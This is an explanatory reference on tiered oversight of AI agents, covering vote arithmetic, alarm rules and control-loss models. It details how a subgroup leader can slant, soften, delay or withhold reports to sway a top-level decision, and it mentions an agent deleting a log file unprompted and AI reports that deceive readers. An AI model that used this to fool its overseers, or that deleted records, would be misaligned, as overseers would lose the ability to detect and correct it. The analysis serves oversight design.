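# Tiered oversight by people or AI systems, and how far reports can be trusted on their way up

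## What is a tiered oversight structure, and why build one?

A tiered oversight structure divides the work of checking among groups that report upward. An overseer is any person or AI system that checks the work or conduct of others. When there are too many overseers for one decision-maker to hear, they work in groups, each led by a member who reports to the next level, or tier. The top tier is the person, committee or AI system that makes the final decision. Large companies and public administrations have long worked this way, and AI researchers now propose it for supervising AI systems.

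Suppose a company runs a large number of AI agents, meaning AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps and act through software tools with little human direction. Each of the company's 729 reviewers checks a share of the agents' actions and writes up one finding. The committee that must decide whether the agents may keep running cannot read 729 findings, so the reviewers form 81 groups of nine. Each group's leader reads the group's nine findings, including their own, and writes one report. The 81 leaders form nine groups of nine, and the leader of each reads nine reports and writes one. The committee receives these nine reports. The structure has three tiers, and nobody has to read more than nine documents.

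### The arithmetic of tiers

The span of control, a term from management research, is the number of people or agents who report to one leader. In the example it is nine. With N reviewers and a span of s, the first round of grouping leaves N/s reports, the second leaves N/s², and the grouping can stop once s or fewer reports remain. The number of tiers is therefore about log N / log s, rounded up. With 729 reviewers and a span of nine, there are exactly three tiers, since 9 × 9 × 9 = 729. A fourth tier would allow 6,561 reviewers, and the committee would still read nine reports.

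The span can vary for the same 729 reviewers, with quite different results:

| Span of control | Tiers | Reports the top tier reads | Findings behind each of those reports | Reports that leaders write in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 3 | 243 | 363 |
| 9 | 3 | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| 27 | 2 | 27 | 27 | 27 |

The structure saves the committee's attention, but the committee no longer sees the findings themselves. If a report is as long as a finding, the committee in the example reads a little over 1% of the text that the reviewers wrote. For the rest, it depends on 90 decisions by other people about what to pass on.

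Narrow spans make each leader's job easier but add leaders between a finding and the top tier. If every leader passes on a given serious finding nine times out of ten, independently of the others, the finding reaches the top tier 90% of the time with a span of 27 (one leader to get past), 81% with a span of nine (two leaders), and 59% with a span of three (five leaders). This assumption favours wide spans, because a leader with 27 findings to read will probably miss more than a leader with three, so the formula alone does not give a best span.

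Research on human organisations does not give a single number either. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) is a Google DeepMind framework for how AI agents should hand tasks to one another and to people. It draws on that research and concludes that the right span depends on the goal, the domain and the relative importance of cost and reliability. Sensitive tasks may justify close and expensive oversight, while less is enough for routine ones. The framework leaves open how many AI agents a human expert can oversee without excessive fatigue and with an acceptably low error rate. An AI agent that coordinates many others is also limited, because it can run short of computing capacity or respond too slowly.

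### What can happen to a report on its way up

From here on, a "report" is anything a leader sends upward, such as a vote, summary, score or alarm. The raw record is the original log, vote or finding that the leader based the report on. Filtering is any choice the leader makes, honest or not, about what to pass on, leave out, reword or delay. Some filtering is unavoidable, because a leader who passed on everything would save the next tier no work.

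Reports can be distorted by compression loss or by slanting. Compression loss is information left out, with no intent to mislead, because a report is shorter than what it describes. Slanting is filtering that moves the top tier's decision towards what the leader prefers. Suppose one reviewer in a group of nine finds that an agent deleted a log file it had no reason to touch, and the other eight find nothing. The leader has half a page and writes that there were no serious problems and one minor irregularity. If the leader thought the deletion was trivial and had little room, this is compression loss. If the leader's own department built the agent and the leader wants to keep it running, the same sentence is slanting. The sentence contains no false statement in either case, and the committee cannot tell which case it is from reading it.

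Compression loss and slanting need different remedies. A longer report, or a rule that leaders must list every unusual event, reduces compression loss. It does much less to prevent slanting, because a leader with a preference can also choose how to fill the extra space. To counter slanting, the top tier needs some access to the raw record, or a bypass channel, which carries information to a higher tier without passing through the leader.

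Compression loss can still do harm. A short account of nine findings tends to describe what most of them have in common, so the exceptional finding is the most likely to be left out, and in oversight it is often the reason for checking.

### Votes, summaries and alarms

Tiered structures differ in what travels upward, and the leader's freedom to filter differs with it.

In a committee of committees, each group of reviewers votes on whether the agents may continue, its leader reports the majority result, and the next tier takes a majority of those results. This is a tiered vote, whereas a direct vote counts all 729 ballots at once. A leader who can report only yes or no has little choice of wording, and anyone who has the ballots can check the count. But the report omits the reasons for the votes and the size of the majority, so a five-to-four vote looks the same as a unanimous one. A tiered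 vote can even produce a different result from a direct vote on the same ballots.

In a chain of delegates, each leader sends up a summary, in words or scores, of what the group found. Many systems of AI agents already have this shape. An orchestrator is an agent that hands out parts of a task, and a subagent does one part and reports back. The orchestrator may answer to another agent or to a person. Tomašev and colleagues describe a chain in which agent A gives a task to agent B, and B passes part of it to agent C. A may have no contract with C and no means of watching it, so B monitors C and sends A a short report. In their sample report, the subtask is complete, with a quality score of 0.87 and five GPU-hours used. A then has to judge how well B monitors, and Tomašev and colleagues add signatures and certification for that purpose. This form of reporting gives the leader the widest choice,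 because a summary has no fixed content, so two honest leaders could write quite different ones from the same material.

In an escalation ladder, lower tiers escalate a case, or pass it up, only when they want it reviewed more closely. This form takes the least work for the top tier, which has nothing to read when nothing is escalated. But if the top tier hears nothing, it may be because nothing went wrong, nobody noticed a problem, or a leader decided not to raise it.

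Tiered oversight therefore depends on its rules for what must be escalated. People cannot approve every step of a long task, so designers have to choose where the work stops for a human decision. They usually base this on how risky, sensitive, and hard to undo an action is. Tomašev and colleagues make the response to a failed subtask depend on reversibility. If the effects are reversible, the system may simply give the subtask to another agent, but a failure in an irreversible and highly critical task should stop the work at once or go to a person. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, says such rules must balance the delay and drain on attention from each interruption against the risk of letting the agent act alone. He adds that the agent itself may have to judge whether to escalate, which gives it some control over its own oversight. Rules that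 escalate too much also defeat their purpose. Tomašev and colleagues warn of alarm fatigue, in which overseers who receive constant and often false alarms stop examining them and approve by habit.

Real structures mix these forms. For example, a leader may send a vote with a paragraph of reasons and also have the right to raise an alarm between meetings.

### Why the question now concerns AI

AI agents produce more work than the people responsible for them can read. In September 2026 the AI developer OpenAI said its researchers were using coding agents throughout the day, often in several sessions at once, and that total use was rising rapidly. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's competitor Anthropic says human review of code has become its new bottleneck. Both companies are describing their own work with their own products, so their accounts are better evidence that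 the problem exists than of its size.

Foster treats human attention as the scarce resource. He argues that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds, and that the overseer's main task becomes deciding which agents and behaviours to examine. Tomašev and colleagues attribute the bottleneck to the effort of verifying long chains of reasoning and switching between tasks, both of which make people worse at finding errors. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI agents, describes the same problem in terms of liability, since the agents' speed and volume exceed what the human legally responsible for them can control. It cites Zhu and colleagues, who find the problem is greatest when a task is easy to perform but hard to verify.

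Asking reviewers to read more does not solve this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term oversight saturation for when agents act faster and in greater volume than their overseers can follow, and describes how review then gets worse. Reviewers come to trust automated outputs and stop forming their own understanding of the task. Repeated approval requests wear down their scrutiny until they approve by reflex, and in time they may lose the skills they need to judge the outputs at all. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes the same approval fatigue among users of current agents, and adds that people agree more readily with an AI system's decision when they see it before making their own. Saturation can go on for a long time before any specific failure gets through, so a company may have a full set of signed approvals even though reviewers checked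 very little.

Some of the evidence comes from people monitoring machines in real time, which is different work from a committee reading nine summaries. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) draws on studies in which one operator monitored several agents, vehicles or robots, and oversight got worse under time pressure or in cluttered conditions. It also reports that operators pay less attention to systems that are usually reliable, and are then less ready to step in when something goes wrong. This loss of attention seems likely to affect committees too, since the tier above has little reason to check the work behind a leader's reports when they are nearly always fine.

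Tiers reduce the work at the top of the structure but not at the bottom, where somebody still has to look at what the agents did. If the agents' output grows ninefold, the company in the example will need 6,561 reviewers, and it probably won't hire that many.

### People, AI systems, or both

People can fill every position in the structure. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, and they expect organisations to spread it over several people and layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist corrects an AI tool's errors in individual scans, developers or safety officers watch for trends over many patients, and compliance officers enforce regulations and contracts. A radiologist who meets a risk she cannot handle can flag it to another layer, which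 is the alarm form with people throughout. Their layers are not always tiers in the sense used here, because a safety officer may check the tool's overall performance directly instead of waiting for a report. Dividing the work can also weaken oversight. When the group applied its framework to a hiring system with two designated overseers, it found a risk that each would leave the responsibility to the other.

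At the other extreme, AI systems fill every role. Some agents do the work, others check it, and an AI system at the top makes the decision. This removes the shortage of reviewers. But *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that AI monitors face the same risks as the agents they monitor, and that identifying a problem does not by itself prevent it.

A structure with AI systems in the lower tiers and people above lies between the two. Critch and Krueger (2020) set it out as a research agenda in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, before today's kind of agents existed. Their proposal, "interpretable hierarchical reporting", has AI systems act as middle managers who would write intelligible reports for people or for other AI systems. Their model is the chief executive of a company with thousands of employees, who meets a small number of managers, reads their summaries,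 asks for more detail, and can ask about matters further down the chain of command. This structure is attractive because the amount of supervision grows exponentially with the number of tiers, the inverse of the relation given above. They hoped this would make close oversight cheap enough for companies and governments to choose it over letting AI systems run unsupervised.

In a second direction, hierarchical human-in-the-loop learning, an AI system that lacks the information or training to act safely sends a query to the level above. People might answer queries only at the top level, or at most or all levels. Critch and Krueger see advantages in having people at most or all levels, since this keeps human skills in use and leaves a person at each point whom the law can hold to account. They compare the arrangement to charity audits in California, where an independent accountant must audit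 the statements of any charity with gross revenue of $2 million or more every year. The state's tax board could not audit every organisation itself, and the accounting firms act as a layer in between. For the arrangement to save time, though, each AI system would have to learn to take many actions on very little human feedback.

Critch and Krueger describe several ways this could go wrong. An institution might put too few people in the structure, to work faster or to avoid accountability. Those people might feel uncomfortable raising the possibility of an unprecedented catastrophe, so their private worries would never affect the collective judgement. Researchers could train AI systems to write reports that people find readable, but Critch and Krueger write that it is unclear how to make sure such reports reflect reality and are not rationalisations. In a related discussion of messages between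 AI systems, they add that training that rewards people's satisfaction with a message more than the accuracy of what they understand from it may produce a system that deceives its readers without anyone having intended it.

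## Does passing votes up through tiers make the final decision less accurate?

If reviewers are competent and judge independently, a tiered vote is slightly less accurate on average than a direct vote, even when every leader reports honestly. A tiered vote can be more accurate when reviewers share the same evidence or when the better-informed ones tend not to vote.

### The jury theorem, with and without tiers

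The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician and philosopher, published the basic result in 1785. A group must choose between two answers, one of which is correct. Each member is right with the same probability p, which is above one half, and the members' errors are independent. Condorcet's jury theorem states that the majority is then right more often as the group grows (counting odd sizes only, to avoid ties), and that its probability of being right approaches 1. For n members that probability is

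M(n, p) = Σ C(n, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(n − j), summed from j = (n + 1)/2 to n,

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j members out of n. Accuracy rises quickly with size. Grofman, Owen and Feld (1983), in *Thirteen Theorems in Search of the Truth*, note that if 13 people are each right 80% of the time, their majority is right more than 99% of the time.

In a tiered vote, the same formula applies again at each tier (Böttcher and Kernell, 2021, *Tradeoffs in Hierarchical Voting Systems*). The majority in a group of k is right with probability p₁ = M(k, p). The next tier takes a majority of k such results, so it is right with probability p₂ = M(k, p₁), and so on up to the top.

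If nine reviewers are each right with probability 0.6, a direct majority vote is right 73.3% of the time. If they vote in three groups of three, each group is right with probability 0.648, and the majority of the groups is right 71.6% of the time. The tiered vote is 1.8 percentage points less accurate than the direct vote but still much more accurate than a single reviewer. These percentages, and later ones without a cited source, are this reference's own calculations.

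All of the lost accuracy comes from five-to-four votes. If six or more reviewers agree, they hold a majority in at least two groups, and both methods give the same answer. But if five agree and are split three, one and one across the groups, they win only one group, and the other four reviewers decide the outcome. This happens in 27 of the 126 ways to place the five. With these reviewers, the tiered vote overturns a right majority in 5.4% of decisions and a wrong one in 3.6%.

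### Why equal groups do worst

Four of nine votes can therefore win a tiered vote if two fall in each of two groups. With 27 reviewers and three tiers, eight votes are enough (2 × 2 × 2), and a dishonest leader could lower the number further. In the company with 729 reviewers, 125 votes (5 × 5 × 5), or 17% of the total, can win, whereas a direct vote requires 365.

If reviewers are independent and each is right with the same probability p, a direct vote is more likely to be right than a tiered vote for every p between 0.5 and 1. Böttcher and Kernell proved this for any number of tiers. *Modelling dependence in simple and indirect majority systems* (Boland, Proschan and Tong, 1989) compared the two methods, and Böttcher and Kernell credit it and another 1989 paper, by Boland alone, with similar results for votes in equal groups. When p is below 0.5, the tiered vote is more likely to be right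 because its accuracy stays closer to 50%.

They also proved that, for large numbers of voters, a two-tier vote is least accurate when the number of groups equals the number of members in each. They found the same for small numbers in numerical checks. With more tiers, the worst arrangement has groups of the same size at every level. For 729 voters in three tiers, that means nine large groups, each made up of nine smaller groups of nine voters, which is the company's structure.

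Accuracy falls because a leader who reports only the winner discards votes. Votes beyond a group's bare majority have no effect at the next tier, and neither do votes for the losing side. With l groups of k members, the smallest winning number of votes is (k + 1)/2 × (l + 1)/2, which equals (kl + k + l + 1)/4. Since the total number of voters, kl, is fixed, this number is smallest when k + l is smallest, which happens when k = l. For 81 voters, Böttcher and Kernell calculate that nine groups of nine can decide with 25 votes, while three groups of 27 or 27 groups of three need 28 and a direct vote needs 41. The fewer votes a win requires, the more often a minority wins, and a minority of competent voters is more likely to be wrong than the majority.

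In *Modular structure within groups causes information loss but can improve decision accuracy*, a modelling study of animal groups, Kao and Couzin (2019) report that the size of the groups matters less than whether groups are used at all. More tiers make the loss larger. The table shows the results for the company's 729 reviewers if each is right only 52% of the time.

| How the 729 vote | Rounds of majority voting | Fewest votes that can win | Probability that the decision is right |
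|---|---|---|---|
| Directly | 1 | 365 | 86.0% |
| Span of 27 | 2 | 196 | 81.0% |
| Span of 9 | 3 | 125 | 77.2% |
| Span of 3 | 6 | 64 | 71.6% |

In hard cases, reviewers do little better than guess. If each reviewer is right 60% of the time, the structure with a span of nine makes the wrong decision about once in 10,000 votes, an error rate most organisations could ignore.

Honest leaders can also avoid the loss by reporting the count instead of the winner. The committee would then add up nine numbers between 0 and 81 and reach the same decision as a direct vote. Reporting only the winner is a form of compression loss that takes almost no effort to fix, so an organisation needs some other reason to keep using a majority of majorities.

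### When a tiered vote can be better

One such reason is that competent people may be the ones who don't vote. Böttcher and Kernell give an example with three groups of five. In two of the groups, only three members vote, and each is right 90% of the time. In the third, all five vote, but each is right only 10% of the time. A direct vote is right 68.5% of the time, because the six competent voters have only one vote more than the five poor ones. The tiered vote is right 94.5% of the time, because each group has one vote at the next tier however many members took part. The example is extreme because the third group's members are so often wrong. If turnout varies between groups but competence does not, the direct vote is still better.

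Reviewers may also fail to be independent, which is probably the more common problem. A secret ballot does not solve it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that people who never influence one another can still make the same mistake because they saw the same evidence, learned the same methods or worked in the same noise and heat. People who are right on most cases may also be wrong on a particular type, such as cases with a convincing but lying witness, and on those a larger group is more likely to be wrong than a smaller one. The entry therefore rejects the idea that very large groups become infallible, but defends the weaker claim that larger groups tend to be more reliable.

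In one setting of Kao and Couzin's model of shared evidence, 51 animals choose between two options. Each animal follows its own evidence with probability 0.6 and a cue they all share with probability 0.4. Its own evidence is right 65% of the time, and the shared cue is right half the time. A direct vote of all 51 is right about 53% of the time, because the shared cue usually determines the result. Kao and Couzin found that the best arrangement was one group of 45, with the other six animals each counting as a group. This raises accuracy to about 58%. They describe it as an effective group size of 18.4, meaning that a direct vote of 18.4 animals would be equally accurate.

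When they required groups of about equal size, the best number of groups was close to the square root of the number of animals. That is the worst number when judgements are independent, so an organisation would need to know how much its reviewers' evidence overlaps before using these results to choose a structure. Both results also assume that individuals are right more than half the time.

Results from the same setting are a reason not to rely on tiers as the remedy. A single animal is right 59% of the time, slightly more often than all 51 animals in their best arrangement, and five animals voting directly are right 62% of the time. Dividing the animals into groups helps only because it reduces the influence of a misleading shared cue. Using fewer reviewers would reduce that influence more effectively, and giving reviewers separate evidence would remove the cause of the problem.

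An opinion leader, someone whose judgement others copy, has a similar effect. In the model that Grofman and colleagues describe, each member copies the leader's vote with probability a and otherwise judges independently. Everyone, including the leader, is right with probability p when judging alone. If the leader is wrong, each other member is right with probability (1 − a)p. A large group can correct the error only if this probability is above one half, so a must be below 1 − 1/(2p), a condition associated with Boland and colleagues. This limit is one in six when p is 0.6 and 37.5% when p is 0.8. Above the limit, a very large group is right only about as often as the leader.

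*Are good leaders truly good?* (2023) argues that even a good opinion leader can make the jury theorem fail, because reliable opinions correlate the beliefs of the people who rely on them.

Dividing reviewers into groups can limit this kind of copying. If all 729 reviewers copy one person who is right 60% of the time, the decision is also right 60% of the time. If each group of nine copies only its own leader, and the 81 leaders judge independently, the tiered vote is right 93.7% of the time. A direct count of the same ballots is right 96.6% of the time. The benefit comes from keeping the groups apart while they form their judgements, and it does not require leaders to combine each group's ballots into one vote afterwards.

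### How many reviewers should it take to raise an alarm?

A majority vote treats the two possible errors alike, but in oversight a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) studies a similar problem in organisations that accept or reject projects. It compares two ways of arranging two reviewers. In series, a project needs approval from both, so if each approves it with probability p, the organisation accepts it with probability p². In parallel, a project that one reviewer rejects goes to the other, and either can accept it, so the probability is p(2 − p). The parallel arrangement accepts more good projects, but also more bad ones.

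For alarms, flagging a case corresponds to approving a project. Suppose 100 of every 10,000 cases are dangerous, and three reviewers judge independently, each flagging 70% of dangerous cases and 10% of safe ones. The figures below are this reference's own calculations, not Sah and Stiglitz's.

| Rule for raising an alarm | Dangerous cases caught | Safe cases wrongly flagged | False alarms per 10,000 cases |
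|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reviewer flags | 97.3% | 27.1% | 2,683 |
| A majority flags | 78.4% | 2.8% | 277 |
| All three flag | 34.3% | 0.1% | 10 |

If any one of the three reviewers can raise the alarm, only about one alarm in 29 is real, which can lead to alarm fatigue. If all three must agree, most alarms are real, but about two thirds of the dangerous cases are missed. In this example, letting any one reviewer raise the alarm is best if a missed danger is more than about 127 times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring all three to agree is best if it is less than about six times as bad, and majority rule is best between those values.

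*Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1988) treats all three rules as versions of one rule, under which at least k of n reviewers must approve. If approving means raising an alarm, the paper's result is that k should be no more than a majority when reviewers miss dangers more often than they flag safe cases and raising an alarm on every case would be better than raising none. When both conditions are reversed, k should be at least a majority.

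Tiers can impose the "all flag" rule without anyone having chosen it. If an alarm goes up only when each leader in turn endorses it, any leader can block it. If each leader must instead approve the agents' continued operation, any leader can stop the agents, and the rule becomes "any one flags", even though the organisation chart is the same. For projects, Sah and Stiglitz prove that requiring both reviewers' approval gives the same decisions as accepting every project unless one of them vetoes it.

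An organisation that wants to save reading time has a reason to prefer a chain of endorsements, but this arrangement also misses the largest number of dangerous cases. With three reviewers in sequence, the second and third read only what the previous reviewer flagged, so the three need about 11,200 readings in total for 10,000 cases. Under "any one flags", each later reviewer reads only what the earlier ones did not flag, and the total is about 27,000. If all three read everything, it is 30,000.

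More reviewers can reduce both errors at once. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization*, a 1985 paper from the same research programme, argues that enough fallible people, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly if cost were no obstacle. How their judgements are combined still matters. Suppose nine reviewers with the same error rates work in three groups, each group's leader reports an alarm if a majority flags the case, and the top tier acts on any alarm. They catch 99.0% of dangerous cases and wrongly flag 8.2% of safe ones. As with votes, both measures improve if the leaders instead send up the number of flags and the top tier acts on three or more out of nine. The reviewers then catch 99.6% and wrongly flag 5.3%.

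All these figures assume that reviewers behave the same way under every rule. Sah and Stiglitz also considered reviewers who choose how much evidence to require, and found that they require more when one approval is enough than when someone else will check the decision. By the same reasoning, a reviewer whose flag alone can stop the agents will probably hesitate more than one whose flag needs two others to agree. The real difference between the "any one flags" and "all flag" rules may therefore be smaller than the table suggests.

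## Where can a subgroup leader's report change the top-level decision?

The calculations so far assumed that leaders report their groups' votes honestly. A dishonest leader can change the top-level decision by influencing six things: what the group writes down, which cases the report mentions, how members' disagreement is turned into one verdict, how sure the wording sounds, when the report is sent up, and whether an alarm is passed up at all. For most of these, the leader doesn't need to write anything false, and the top tier is unlikely to notice the change from the report alone.

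### One finding on its way to the committee

In the company with 729 reviewers, the finding about the deleted log file reaches the committee only if two leaders pass it on: the leader of the reviewer's group of nine, and the leader one tier up, who reports for 81 reviewers.

The group's leader can affect the finding before sending anything. Suppose the reviewer tells a group meeting that the agent deleted a log file, and the leader suggests writing it up as "log file missing". The entry is true, but a disk error could also explain a missing file. Even an investigator who distrusts the leader and consults the raw record will start from that entry. The committee sees no gap in the findings. To notice the change, it would have to speak to the reviewer or examine the system the agent worked on, where the best evidence would have been the deleted file.

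The leader one tier up has one page to report what 81 reviewers found, and has to choose which cases to mention. The committee knows how many reviewers there are, so it knows that the page leaves out most of the findings. It does not know whether the cases on the page are the worst or the mildest. If it asked for eight of the 81 findings, chosen at random, it would have about a one in ten chance of getting the one about the deletion.

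Leaders also have to turn disagreement into a single verdict. Suppose the nine reviewers score the risk from 1 to 10, and eight of them give it a 1 while the reviewer who found the deletion gives it a 9. The average is 1.9, the median is 1 and the highest score is 9. A leader could honestly report any of these, and a committee that receives only one number cannot tell that another method would have produced an alarming one. The committee could notice this if it had fixed the method in advance and could see all nine scores.

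Changes in wording are harder to check. The reviewer wrote that the agent deleted the file without any instruction to do so. The group's leader writes that the agent "appears to have" deleted it, and the next leader mentions "a possible irregularity in file handling". Neither leader has said anything false. If the reviewer was 80% sure something was wrong and each leader's wording lowers that by ten percentage points, the committee will be 60% sure, which is too low if it acts only at 70%. Leaders can weaken a report this way without meaning to mislead. An article about experts in large organisations on the economics website Econlib points out that replacing technical terms with everyday ones removes precision, and that a reader several steps away may take a metaphor literally. The committee could spot the change only by comparing the reviewer's sentence with the version it received.

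A report can also be complete and accurate but arrive after the committee has decided. Leaders often have a good reason to wait, because an unchecked finding may be wrong. But if each of two leaders takes a week to check it, the agents run for two more weeks, and a monthly meeting may pass. The committee can see the delay only if the report gives the date of the original finding as well as the date the leader signed it.

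The leader's last choice is whether to forward an alarm. If the leader withholds it, the committee cannot tell that anyone raised one.

The committee can ask a leader for more detail, but according to the Econlib article, clarification is harder to get in a large organisation because the person asking does not speak directly to the expert. The committee also has to know what to ask about, which it learns mostly from earlier reports. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) simulates this problem with one superior and one completely honest subordinate. Small random errors affect every order, question and answer, and a superior with poorer information asks poorer questions. In eight of ten runs, each covering 100 rounds of decisions, the superior's control collapsed suddenly and never recovered. It also collapsed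 in the other two when the simulation ran longer.

The collapse depends on the assumption that poor questions do disproportionate damage to answers. When answers got worse only in proportion to the questions, there was no collapse. It appeared when van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn raised question quality to the power of 1.2. They base the assumption on memory experiments and say that the model proves nothing, but the model does show how follow-up questions can fail as a safeguard even when nobody is dishonest.

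### How much power one leader has

We can measure a leader's power using the nine reviewers from the previous section, who are each right 60% of the time. All figures in this part are this reference's own calculations. The reviewers vote in three groups of three on a case that is in fact unsafe, and one of the three leaders always reports "safe". The decision is then right only if both other groups are right. Each is right with probability 0.648, so the chance of a correct decision falls from 71.6% to 42.0% (0.648 × 0.648). If all nine reviewers instead vote directly and one always votes "safe", at least five of the other eight must be right, and the chance falls from 73.3% to 59.4%.

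The leader does more damage because a false report also cancels the votes of the other two members of the group. This effect grows with the number of people a leader reports for. The table shows the effect for the company's three tiers of nine, when each honest reviewer has a 52% chance of judging an unsafe case correctly.

| Who always reports "safe" | Reviewers covered by that report | Probability that the decision is right |
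|---|---|---|
| Nobody | – | 77.2% |
| One reviewer | 1 | 76.4% |
| One leader of a group of nine | 9 | 74.1% |
| One leader who reports to the committee | 81 | 63.9% |

A leader can change the top-level decision by misreporting only split votes, which are the easiest to misreport because at least one member agrees with the false result. Suppose that one of the three leaders in the smaller example reports unanimous votes honestly but reports "safe" whenever the group is split. This leader lowers the chance of a correct decision to 51.8%, doing two thirds as much damage as a leader who always reports "safe".

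Average accuracy can hide the problem. In safe cases, a leader who always reports "safe" is always right, and the top-level decision is correct 87.6% of the time instead of 71.6%. If one case in a hundred is unsafe and reviewers are right 60% of the time in both kinds of case, the dishonest leader raises overall accuracy from 71.6% to 87.2%. A committee that judged the structure by this average would conclude it had improved, although it now misses well over half of the unsafe cases.

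With reviewers this poor, the committee could notice the pattern, because an honest leader would report "safe" ten times in a row only about once in 80 attempts. But if each reviewer is right 95% of the time, honest leaders also report "safe" in about 98% of cases, so ten in a row would not stand out.

### An alarm that two leaders may stop

Leaders have even more power over alarms, because any leader in the chain can stop an alarm alone. In the previous section's example, where any one of three reviewers can raise the alarm, they raise it in 97.3% of dangerous cases. If two successive leaders each forward an alarm half the time, it reaches the top tier in 0.973 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 24.3%, of dangerous cases. This reference also calculated these figures itself.

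When the two leaders each forward half of the alarms without regard to their merits, 24.3% of dangerous cases reach the committee, along with about 670 false alarms per 10,000 cases. The strictest rule in the previous section, which required all three reviewers to agree, caught more dangerous cases (34.3%) and raised only ten false alarms per 10,000 cases. Filtering alarms is useful only if leaders can tell the real ones from the false ones. For 90% of dangerous cases to reach the committee, each leader would have to forward about 96% of the real alarms.

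The committee also learns little from the absence of an alarm. Suppose again that one case in a hundred is dangerous. If every alarm reached the committee, a case without one would have a 0.04% chance of being dangerous. With the two leaders in between, the chance is 0.8%, only slightly lower than the 1% the committee would assume without any reviewers.

### Models of loss per level

Economists have long had a simpler account, in which each tier loses a share of the information it receives. Gordon Tullock, who had spent nine years in the US foreign service, described this in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) as "whispering down the lane". An Econlib essay by Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson quotes him as expecting error to increase exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message. The quoted statement describes a tendency and gives no error rate.

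Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, turned the idea into a formula, which van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reproduce with long extracts from his argument. Let α be the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate actually carries out. In an organisation with n levels there are n − 1 links between the top and the bottom. If every link has the same α, the fraction that survives is α^(n − 1), and the control loss is

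1 − α^(n − 1).

Links can differ in accuracy. In an example from van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, one link passes on 90% of the instructions correctly and the next passes on 95%, so 85.5% (0.90 × 0.95) get through both correctly.

Williamson based the model on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments, in which people passed a story or drawing along a chain. One drawing of an owl became a recognisable cat after eighteen people copied it in turn, each from the previous copy. Bartlett noted that the participants often believed they had left out only unimportant details. A subgroup leader may likewise vouch sincerely for a summary after changing its meaning.

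Williamson used the formula to explain why firms do not grow without limit. Eventually, adding another level costs more in lost control than it earns. He counted both the information lost on the way up and the detail lost from instructions on the way down, so α does not measure the accuracy of reports alone. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* simulated his model for organisations with three to eleven levels, and also examined control that deteriorates from level to level. With a constant α of 0.9, the loss rises from 19% at three levels to 65% at eleven.

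The model also allows a fairer comparison of wide and narrow spans than one in which every leader performs equally well. In van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn's example of 100 workers, there are two links between the top and the workers if each manager has ten subordinates, and three if each has five. Managers with fewer subordinates can give each one more time, so α should be higher. If α is 0.9 with a span of ten, it has to exceed 0.932 with a span of five to make up for the extra link. Whether having five fewer subordinates improves a manager's accuracy that much would have to be measured.

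In 2026 the same formula reappeared for chains of AI agents. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, consider a user who instructs an orchestrator, which instructs a specialised agent, which uses a software tool. If each step loses a share ε of what the user intended, the share lost after k steps is

1 − (1 − ε)^k.

This is Williamson's formula with α = 1 − ε and k = n − 1. At ε = 0.03, the loss is 14.1% over five steps and 26.3% over ten. Darapaneni and colleagues present it as a conceptual model, and the 3% is assumed, not measured. Their chain carries instructions down, whereas a leader's report goes up. The formula is the same in either direction, but the rate of loss may differ because instructions usually become more detailed as they are passed down, while reports have to become shorter as they are passed up.

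Neither version supports the strongest reading of Tullock's remark. When each level loses a fixed share of what reaches it, the amount that survives shrinks exponentially, but each added level adds less to the total loss than the one before, because less reaches it.

### When the formula is wrong

The formula treats each leader's losses as independent, but in practice leaders may all leave out the same things. When five leaders in a chain each pass on 90% of findings independently, 59% reach the top, as in the earlier comparison of spans. If all five instead omit the same 10%, because their reporting form has no place for that kind of finding, 90% reach the top, but the top tier never learns of any finding of that kind. Sending a copy through a second chain of five leaders raises the 59% to 83%, because a finding that one chain drops may get through the other, but it doesn't recover findings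 that have no place on the form.

Williamson also assumed that no later level systematically repairs what an earlier one has damaged. The economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller disagreed in 1980, arguing that with effective monitoring an organisation could grow without limit and lose no efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because a copy cannot be more faithful than its original. They also rely on a later mathematical refutation to reject Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz's 1978 argument that extra levels do not limit an organisation's size if employees cannot tell when someone is monitoring them.

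Their objection to Marris and Mueller holds when each person has only the previous person's version, as in Bartlett's chains. A leader who can open the raw record can restore what a colleague left out. Suppose each level loses 10% of the correct information but recovers 30% of whatever is missing by checking the record. The correct share then never falls below 75%, however many levels there are. Without any checking, it falls to 35% after ten levels. Darapaneni and colleagues recommend that at least one agent in a chain check its information against an independent source. In their ten-step example, a perfect check after the fifth step would reduce the final loss from 26.3% to 14.1%.

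Such repairs require something to check against. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, AI agents do well in software engineering because errors surface quickly and programs can verify the output. In long-range planning, there is no way to tell whether a plan was the best one, and early errors compound with every later step. Reports about an agent's conduct are probably harder to check than software but easier than long-range plans. Anyone with the system's records can check whether a file was deleted, but it is harder to check whether the deletion was serious.

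The formula fits least well when the loss is deliberate, because random errors partly cancel while slanting in one direction adds up. Suppose three successive leaders pass on a risk score, and each makes a random error of about five points, upwards as often as downwards. The typical error at the top is 5 × √3, or about nine points, in either direction. If each leader instead deliberately lowers the score by five points, it arrives 15 points too low every time.

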